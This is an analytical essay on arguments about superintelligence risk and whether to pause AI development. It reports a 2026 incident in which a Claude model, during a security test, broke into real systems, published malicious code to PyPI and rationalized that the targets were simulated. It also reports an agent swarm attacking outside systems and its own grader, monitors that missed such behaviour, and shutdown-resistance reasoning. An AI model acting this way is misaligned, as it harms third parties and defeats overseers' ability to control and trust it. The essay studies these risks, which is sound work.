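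"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its result to the video game *Pac-Man*. If the ghosts catch the player, the game ends on one frozen screen, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of end states. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, including functions that have nothing to do with the real score. The proof doesn't assume any ambition, so it is a good answer to critics who say that fears of power-seeking machines only project human ambition onto software.

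But the theorem proves less than its fame suggests, because developers do not choose rewards at random. "Most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards, all counted equally. In the example, developers could choose one of the six arrangements in which "off" is best. Turner and colleagues accept this, though they suspect that in a complicated world it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

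The theorem is also about optimal policies, which training does not produce. A trained network behaves in whatever ways earned reward during training, and it may never have learned that an off switch exists. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's later thesis, extends the result to near-optimal policies, but nobody has shown that large trained models are near-optimal in the real world. The original theorem also assumes that the system can observe everything relevant about its situation. Even within the model, gaining power is not always the best choice, and the original paper includes a small example world where it is best for only a third of random reward functions.

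Turner and colleagues showed that resistance to shutdown can follow from the structure of a situation, without anyone having designed it in. They say that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent systems will seek power, and they had no formal account of when a power-seeking system would take power away from people.

### What trained systems did in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four cases in which a Claude model was being tested on breaking into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieving a secret piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In all four cases, Claude broke into real systems belonging to third parties.

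In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious code on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it tried to get a phone number to sign up for one, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email service and published the code, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the code within an hour.

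This is a clear example of instrumental reasoning, because the model looked for money and a phone number only as steps towards a piece of secret text. It is also relevant to the chess objection, because the testers intended a closed exercise and the model searched far outside it for a solution. But the model never tried to protect itself or gain power for later use, which are the convergent aims that matter most to the argument.

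Anthropic attributed the incident to recklessness combined with biased reasoning. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the code to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions.

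Anthropic then reran the moment when the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that possibility in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in around 45% of runs, as often as before. It stopped uploading by that route only when told bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs.

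This weakens the hope that training on human data will give AI human values. Mythos 5 could state the relevant moral rule but then produced excuses for getting around it, much as a person might. Models that learn from people may learn to rationalize as well as to follow moral rules.

The case also resembles the green sign, because the assumption "this is only a simulation" was usually correct in training, where many of Anthropic's exercises are simulations, and became dangerous outside it. Anthropic thinks this may have biased its models, though it found no definite root cause. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and Claude's sincere belief that the targets were simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. If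 a developer with full access to a model can misread it in this way, the premise that nobody can reliably check a system's goals looks sound for now.

Other findings weaken the most pessimistic version of the argument. In these four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises that rewarded it for respecting limits also showed less biased reasoning. Training therefore reduced the dangerous tendency, at least in tests where the model really was in a simulation.

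The finding of no concealment has limits. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its operators would not read the answer, compared with 13% otherwise. The assessment also leaves out a case described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

None of these models was a superintelligence, and they were following instructions to attack something, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. The incidents are good evidence that training can leave a capable system with harmful tendencies that its makers neither intended nor noticed before release. Because none of these models had to choose between its task and its own survival, the incidents are weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would resist its makers.

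### Mistakes that people cannot undo

The last premise, which the lay argument and the gorilla problem share, is that people might not get a second attempt. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Bostrom adds that a system's past good behaviour might be poor evidence of how it will behave later, because it could cooperate while that served its goal and then turn on people once it expected to do better without them.

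The shutdown example shows how this might happen. Suppose now that an attempt to disable the switch can fail, and that people shut the system down for good if it does. If attempts succeed half the time, an attempt is worth 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.90, so the system leaves it alone. If attempts succeed 99% of the time, an attempt is worth 0.97, so the system tries to disable the switch, even though its goal has not changed. Engineers who tested the weaker version would have seen it obey every time and might have concluded that the stronger one was safe.

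Critics can answer that AI capability grows in steps rather than jumping from harmless to unstoppable. A system that reasons badly about when to rebel would probably try too early and give people a warning. Developers can also use other AI systems as guards, and a machine that depends on people for electricity and repairs has good reason to keep them around. In Field's survey, 35% of experts agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The few safety researchers in the sample disagreed strongly, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics.

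The 2026 incidents provide evidence for both sides. Anthropic found that its newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this sort of behaviour. But another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the behaviour as harmless. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, and about 50% once Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record. One of the four break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. People recovered easily, since the harm was small and the model was not trying to stop them. The premise concerns a system that would try to stop them, so critics and supporters both have to extrapolate from these incidents.

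Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", humanity will die out. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* makes the more moderate claim that disaster is likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

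A probability above 90% is hard to reach through five premises. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To get above 90% overall, each needs to be about 98% likely. Orthogonality may well deserve that much confidence, since it is only a claim about what is possible. The evidence is too mixed to justify the same confidence in the premises about what training produces and whether people could recover. MIRI could reply that disaster could happen in other ways, so one false premise would not make people safe, but each of those ways would need its own argument.

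Many people who share the worry are less certain about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes most people in AI safety, including the reviewer, as "uncertain and confused". 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including one titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

The case for delaying superintelligence does not depend on extinction being certain. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because societies impose strict controls on far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power.

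## The expert cases against stopping

Scher and colleagues want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Many experts oppose a halt, for two different reasons. Some think superintelligence is the wrong thing to worry about, because AI will spread slowly and under human control, as earlier technologies did. Others expect superintelligence soon and would build it even though they accept that it might kill everyone.

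Defenders of the AI companies sometimes argue both that AI is an ordinary technology and that it could soon end ageing or give one government a permanent advantage. These arguments weaken each other, because a technology that could do either of those things would not be ordinary, and no country needs to race for an ordinary technology as though the winner would rule the world.

### AI as a normal technology

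The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best-known version of the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed most of life but remained tools. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts because both treat AI as something like a separate species. They mean "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

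The prediction depends on the gap between inventing something and using it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into stages. A laboratory develops a method, such as the large language model, and a company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Some people try the product early, but people and organisations adapt their work to it only later. The first stage can go very fast without speeding up the last. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests, but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in an American hospital system.

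Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. People today have roughly the same brains as their Bronze Age ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, a very clever machine without money, equipment or legal authority can do little, and people decide how much of each to give it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They also doubt that AI can greatly exceed human ability at some of the tasks that matter most. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

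They therefore prefer resilience to a ban. Resilience means preparing society to absorb attacks and accidents, whoever causes them. An email filter, for instance, can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. A ban tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, and they think it would fail because the knowledge spreads and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. They think it would also leave a few organisations in control of AI, so that one failure could do more damage.

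The 2026 evidence on AI adoption is mixed. About half of American workers told Ipsos that AI had saved them time. That is fast adoption for chatbots, which reached the public only in late 2022, but saving some time is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around AI.

The theory fits less well inside the AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. A company that uses its own model for its own research does not have to wait for customers, regulators or retrained staff, so most of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe do not apply.

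Narayanan said in a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Others doubt that such a discontinuity is coming, including the futurist Ramez Naam in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI is starting to improve itself and still expect the results to take decades to reach the rest of the economy.

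Safety researchers have a more basic objection, that slow adoption restrains only those who wait for permission. Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. No customer had to adopt these agents before they could do harm. They had no legal authority or money, but their network access and skill were enough to get them into other people's machines.

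Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can answer that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, as failures in a resilient society are supposed to. Amodei replies that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet. Resilience works only if society survives the first bad failure and can learn from it, but the incident shows only that society can survive a small one.

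One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly "because people would like it to be true". That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun has argued for years that people confuse intelligence with a wish for power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced that wish to evolution in a 2019 *Scientific American* essay. Humans descend from social animals that competed for rank, so they have a drive to dominate and assume that anything intelligent must share it. Orangutans are intelligent, but they live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating others. A machine did not evolve this way and would have the drive only if somebody built it in. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), adding that being smart is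 different from wanting something.

Pinker finds it reassuring that a clever machine need not seek power. His point is nearly identical to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and it worries safety researchers because a clever machine also need not pursue what is good for people.

The main reply to LeCun is instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with no drive to dominate can still seek power as a means to some ordinary goal. Stuart Russell made this argument to him in a 2019 online exchange, using the example of a robot that resists being switched off because that would stop it from fetching coffee. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that people could build other machines to stop one that misbehaved.

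With this answer, LeCun's argument no longer depends on machines lacking dangerous incentives, but it does depend on developers being able to install safeguards and check that they work. That was a fair assumption for machines whose objectives developers wrote explicitly, but it is much less safe for trained models. In 2026, for example, Anthropic misjudged for weeks why its own model had attacked real systems.

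The incidents of 2026 support LeCun on the narrow point, since no model in Anthropic's four cases appeared to want power for its own sake. But Claude Mythos 5 did seek money as a means to its task, which is the behavior safety researchers warn about. According to Amodei, some agents in the OpenAI swarm sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, so they showed neither a drive to dominate nor a strong attachment to survival. This fits Bostrom's older claim that a system has more reason to protect its goal than to protect itself. It also shows that intelligent software can become dangerous without a human-like hunger for power.

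Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. In a 2019 *New York Times* article, she argued that a machine could not be intelligent enough to outwit humanity yet fail to understand what people meant by their instructions. In her view, goals, values and common sense are part of intelligence, and engineers cannot simply attach one to another. This conflicts with Pinker's argument, which requires goals to be separate from intelligence.

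Mitchell's argument is strong against the crudest scenarios, in which a machine destroys the world by taking an order too literally, because today's models usually interpret instructions as people intend. But a system can interpret an instruction correctly and still not follow it, as when Mythos 5 correctly stated the rule against real attacks and then broke it.

LeCun and Mitchell also think that "general intelligence" is a poor concept, because human abilities are a specialised bundle. LeCun repeated this in December 2025, around the time he left Meta to start his own company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do absolutely everything. The complaint seriously weakens forecasts, because the dates can depend heavily on the definition used. Grace and colleagues got median dates 69 years apart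 from two ways of describing full automation. The complaint weakens the case for caution less, because a system that could outplan every government in finance and cyberattacks would be dangerous even if it could not do physical tasks such as folding a shirt and nobody agreed on what to call it.

LeCun's technical doubts had wide support until recently. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 475 members of the main American AI association, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In their own 2024 survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. AI's progress since then makes it harder to be confident that today's methods are close to a dead end.

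### The people who would die waiting

The second camp accepts most of the claims that the first denies. Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to make philosophers take the danger of superintelligence seriously, now gives the most careful argument for building it fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during a risky operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might cure both.

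His simplest calculation considers only people now alive, who have on average about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

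Few people would accept a 97% chance of immediate death in return for a small chance of living for many centuries, and Bostrom does not suggest that they should. If waiting makes the machine safer, launching at once is often a mistake even by his standard. He therefore lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying of other causes. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

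(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r measures how fast safety research reduces the risk. His formula gives the following waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years |
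| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the first row, where safety research progresses slowly, the best choice under the model is to launch a machine with a 19% chance of killing everyone, because each further year of waiting would lose more expected life than it saved.

That result depends heavily on the formula's simplified death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, a year. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Most people are fairly young and will die later, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the formula assumes. With the actual death rate, the launch point in the first row drops from 19% to about 6%, and someone who starts with a 20% risk should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months. The comparison with surgery still holds,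 but there is much less reason to hurry.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, caring less about the distant future generally favours waiting longer, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life. Expecting a much better quality of life after superintelligence favours going sooner. He also suspects that safety research will advance fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to study, because they can then run tests on that system and use it to help with the research. So he recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

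The best launch date also varies from person to person. Old, sick and very poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would launch earlier. This is a serious challenge to comfortable people in rich countries who want to wait indefinitely. Amodei makes the same point, drawing on the death of his father from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

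The largest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is people who have not been born yet. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a fifty-year delay would only postpone some benefits. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile to reduce the risk of extinction. He still holds that view, and says in a note to online readers that he left it out of the paper for length and that any final judgement would have to take it into account.

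Even people who care only about the living may want more than extra years of life. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader objected that ordinary people also want the world not to end. The mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom has influenced him greatly, and at 58 he is about the age at which Bostrom's calculation should start to appeal. Yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls such arguments for going faster "abhorrent".

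### Careful builders and careless ones

Company leaders add that their own restraint would not stop anyone else. Dario Amodei makes the best version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, and he rejects the image of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He concludes that the world is safer if careful people are among the leaders, because they can invent safety methods that others copy and show governments which rules are practical.

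He calls this a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

But another careful company is also another competitor. Suppose a careless company's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing disaster, and a careful rival, whose system would have a 10% chance, joins the race with even odds of winning. The overall risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry, and hurrying raises each company's risk by half, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, which is higher than the original 20%. With these invented figures, the careful company's entry reduces the overall risk only if hurrying raises each company's risk by less than a third.

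Amodei acknowledges this tension. He writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but "also accelerates the field", and he believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. There is some historical reason to doubt this. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI alone, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over similar worries. Both moves produced another leading developer. Nobody can observe what would have happened if these founders had stayed out, so the claim that they reduced the total risk is hard to test.

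The strategy also assumes that careful work can make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If MIRI's technical case is right, even a careful builder using today's methods would fail. It therefore matters how much careful work reduces the risk, and Amodei gives no estimate.

### Rivals, and the difficulty of checking a ban

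Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of him, describes the futures he fears, including a global dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone. His company, Anthropic, wants to keep China behind by limiting its access to computer chips. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up.

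A country that stops alone would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If America and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates America cannot get that time by slowing down alone.

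Whether rivals would keep an agreement depends partly on how dangerous they think superintelligent AI is. Suppose each government values winning safely at 10, its rival winning safely at −5, a disaster for everyone at −100, and nobody building at zero. If both race, each has even odds of winning. Below about a 2.4% chance of disaster, both prefer racing to a joint halt. Between 2.4% and 9%, both would do better if they stopped, but each would gain by cheating, so an agreement needs strict verification. Above 9%, a government would lose by cheating on average, even without verification, because the risk of disaster outweighs the gain from winning. Each side must still believe the other sees the danger the same way, since a government that expects its rival to race will want to race too.

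These values are invented, but the pattern helps explain why the race argument is most persuasive to people who think the risk is moderate. At the median researcher's estimate of 5%, a ban would be worth having, but there would also be an incentive to break it.

Bostrom lists many ways a ban could go wrong even if governments agreed to it. Work might move to secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI would leap forward afterward. A temporary ban might become permanent, and the system for enforcing it might turn into a tool of dictatorship. He thinks a short pause by a company with a clear lead is less risky, because it ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, which leaves very little time for such a pause.

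### Verified slowdowns

Supporters of a halt reply that training advanced AI is easier to detect than the race argument suggests. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that located existing chips, tracked new ones and inspected how their owners used them. Anyone with more computing power than the equivalent of 16 H100s, AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the excess at a monitored site.

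The agreement would prohibit any new training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10²², a hundredth of that size. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so another run of that size would be banned. People could keep using existing AI. Because better algorithms would allow more capable models under the same limit, the agreement would also restrict some research. Research is harder to police than a building full of chips because new ideas don't require a large supply of electricity.

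Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty, America would give up its lead, everyone would forgo some benefits, and inspections could leak secrets. They also admit that no government yet has the political will for the treaty, and that it would work less well the longer governments waited. In response to Bostrom's fear of dictatorship, they accept that their plan creates some authoritarian risk but think the present race creates more.

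The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes a milder alternative, a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, slowly and openly, and share nearly everything except their models' weights. The plan meets some of Bostrom's objections because it has an end date and lets researchers study increasingly capable systems. It would still depend on each government's confidence that the other was not racing in secret.

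### The leaders' call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from models as weak as those of 2023. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers had plenty to learn but too little time.

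Other leaders agreed within hours. Sam Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk and Hassabis also agreed, according to Isaac (2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). By Berkowitz's count, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

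They called for slowing the race, but none of them proposed ending it. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. In the first step of his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. Finally, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, Amodei proposed laws to require such evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

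Anthropic also asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. A ban could preserve the lead that gives American companies room to slow down, but it may also make China less willing to sign an agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports a more cynical reading from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A general slowdown tends to benefit whichever company is ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

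What the leaders conceded matters more to the argument than their motives. Companies have long said that they cannot slow down because their competitors will not. That excuse was weaker within the United States after four of the main competitors had said in public that they should slow down. The remaining obstacles were competition law, China and doubt about whether the companies would delay products and give up revenue when the time came, which is harder than promising to slow down together.

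### What would change each camp's mind

For those who see AI as a normal technology, the decisive question is whether AI that does AI research will produce a sudden jump in what AI can do in the wider world. Narayanan has said that such a jump is the sort of event that would make his framework no longer useful. If automated research keeps accelerating, and the resulting systems can gain money, access and influence without waiting for people to grant them, people who share his view should start to worry about superintelligence. If progress slows because experiments need scarce chips, or because new abilities take decades to spread, people who expect superintelligence soon should become less confident.

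For those who would build despite the danger, the decision depends on how much safer extra time would make AI. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Evidence that dangerous tendencies survive each new training method, and become harder to detect as models improve, should therefore make him more inclined to stop. In Bostrom's model, the case for a long delay is strongest when the risk is high and safety research reduces it steadily but slowly. For people who would build mainly because of China, the decision depends instead on whether inspectors could find a secret training project before it finished.

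## Does the fear come from fiction?

In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's complaint that the AI safety world was split between people with fixable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Some suspect that the public's fears come from films too, and they have some reason to. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, brought up Terminator himself when reporters asked him about AI.

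The complaint combines two claims, that the stories get the danger wrong and that people fear superintelligence because of the stories. Either could be true without the other. A film may change nobody's mind even if it is accurate, and millions of people may come away from a silly one afraid of something that happens to be real.

### How the machines go wrong

In six of the best-known stories, people lose control of something they made for quite different reasons.

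| Story | What goes wrong | Match with the technical case | What the technical case does not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Goethe's poem, 1797) | An enchanted broom fetches water as ordered, and the boy cannot stop it | Strong: the order leaves out what he wants, and he has no off switch | Magic, a master who returns in time |
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | A scientist abandons the creature he made, and it takes revenge | Weak: he did not foresee what he was making | Resentment, a body |
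| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Exploited artificial workers revolt and kill all but one human | Partial: people depend on workers they can no longer overpower | Resentment, bodies |
| HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | A ship's computer with conflicting orders kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it | Strong: it resists shutdown to protect its mission | A human victory |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A defence computer built to keep the peace imposes it by threatening nuclear strikes | Strong: a sensible goal, unacceptable methods and no off switch | Very little, since the computer wins |
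| Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984) | A defence network attacks humanity when people try to switch it off | Strong: it treats people as a threat to its survival | Robot soldiers, a human victory |

LeCun's objection, that people wrongly give machines the drives of a social animal, fits *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* best, because their creatures resent bad treatment as a person would. But both works also contain a part of the modern argument that doesn't depend on resentment. Victor Frankenstein destroys a second, half-finished creature because he fears that the pair would have offspring and threaten humankind, so he decides not to build something he could not control. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", customers and governments keep ordering robots, so the factory keeps shipping them even as trouble spreads.

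In the *Terminator* films, Skynet attacks people to protect itself, though many people remember it as hating humanity. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a character in the first film says the network "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. This is close to instrumental convergence, because Skynet attacks people as a means of staying switched on. skluug reads HAL in the same way. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001* adds an earlier cause, HAL's conflicting orders to report truthfully to the crew and to hide the purpose of the voyage from them.

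*Colossus* comes closest to the premise that people could not undo a mistake. The computer's designers seal it off to stop enemies from tampering with it, so the designers cannot alter it either.

Most films let the humans fight back for reasons that have little to do with probability. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning, and says this "wouldn't be much fun to watch". A superintelligence that cooperated until it was sure of winning would give a screenwriter little to work with. Killer-robot films may therefore make the danger look more survivable than the technical case suggests. skluug concedes that "worse than Terminator" is the honest description if superintelligence is part of the danger.

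In each of the six stories, either somebody gives the machine its purpose or the creature has recognisably human feelings. None shows a goal that emerged from training without anyone choosing it, as happened with the robot that learned to follow green signs. The broom is the closest match for what Anthropic's models did in 2026, since they also carried a task far beyond what anyone wanted. But Claude Mythos 5 broke a rule it had stated itself, while the broom had no rule against flooding the house.

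Many people who warn about AI dislike comparisons to science fiction. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The institute has sponsored contests for stories in which AI turns out well. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom skluug quotes, thinks science fiction has damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture robots with guns conclude that the subject is ridiculous. If she is right, science fiction makes some people less worried about AI.

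### Scientists who borrowed from stories

Experts were using fiction to talk about intelligent machines long before *The Terminator*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) told listeners to a BBC discussion programme that they should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In the novel, a society has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve to dominate people. Turing first gave his own reasons, which were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. How seriously he meant the prediction is debatable. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article, treats it as irony with a serious purpose and notes that he was also talking about intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

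Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), relied more heavily on stories in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He retold the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. He wrote that many such tales assume magic is "literal-minded". He thought people should expect the same trouble from a machine too fast for them to interrupt, unless they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

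He also gave examples that didn't involve magic. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. A machine that learned to fight nuclear war from war games might win on points even as the country was destroyed, if the scoring rules left out national survival.

Wiener's evidence came from existing machines. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. From this he argued that a machine could outgrow its designer's understanding, and that people might not learn when to turn it off until it was too late. He saw a similar contradiction in slavery, because an owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His argument doesn't depend on the fairy tales, since the bottle factory example also supports it.

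In 1960, he complained that ordinary people were too relaxed about machines, the opposite of today's complaint about the public. He thought they were relaxed because they assumed that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in.

According to Drezner, experts and the public both turn to stories because human history offers almost no examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, and many of the examples people do have are fictional. When the investor Ian Hogarth warned about advanced AI in the *Financial Times*, he compared it to research that makes viruses more dangerous, but he also mentioned *Jurassic Park*. Drezner is surprised that such references to fiction are not more common.

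### Whether films change minds

ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who wonders how the debate over autonomous weapons would differ "if James Cameron had not made the Terminator movies". Nobody can observe a world without those films, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran the most direct test and described it in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. Some questions called the weapons "killer robots" and others used a neutral name. Half the respondents said which science fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order.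 If the films caused opposition to the weapons, reminding people of them first might increase it.

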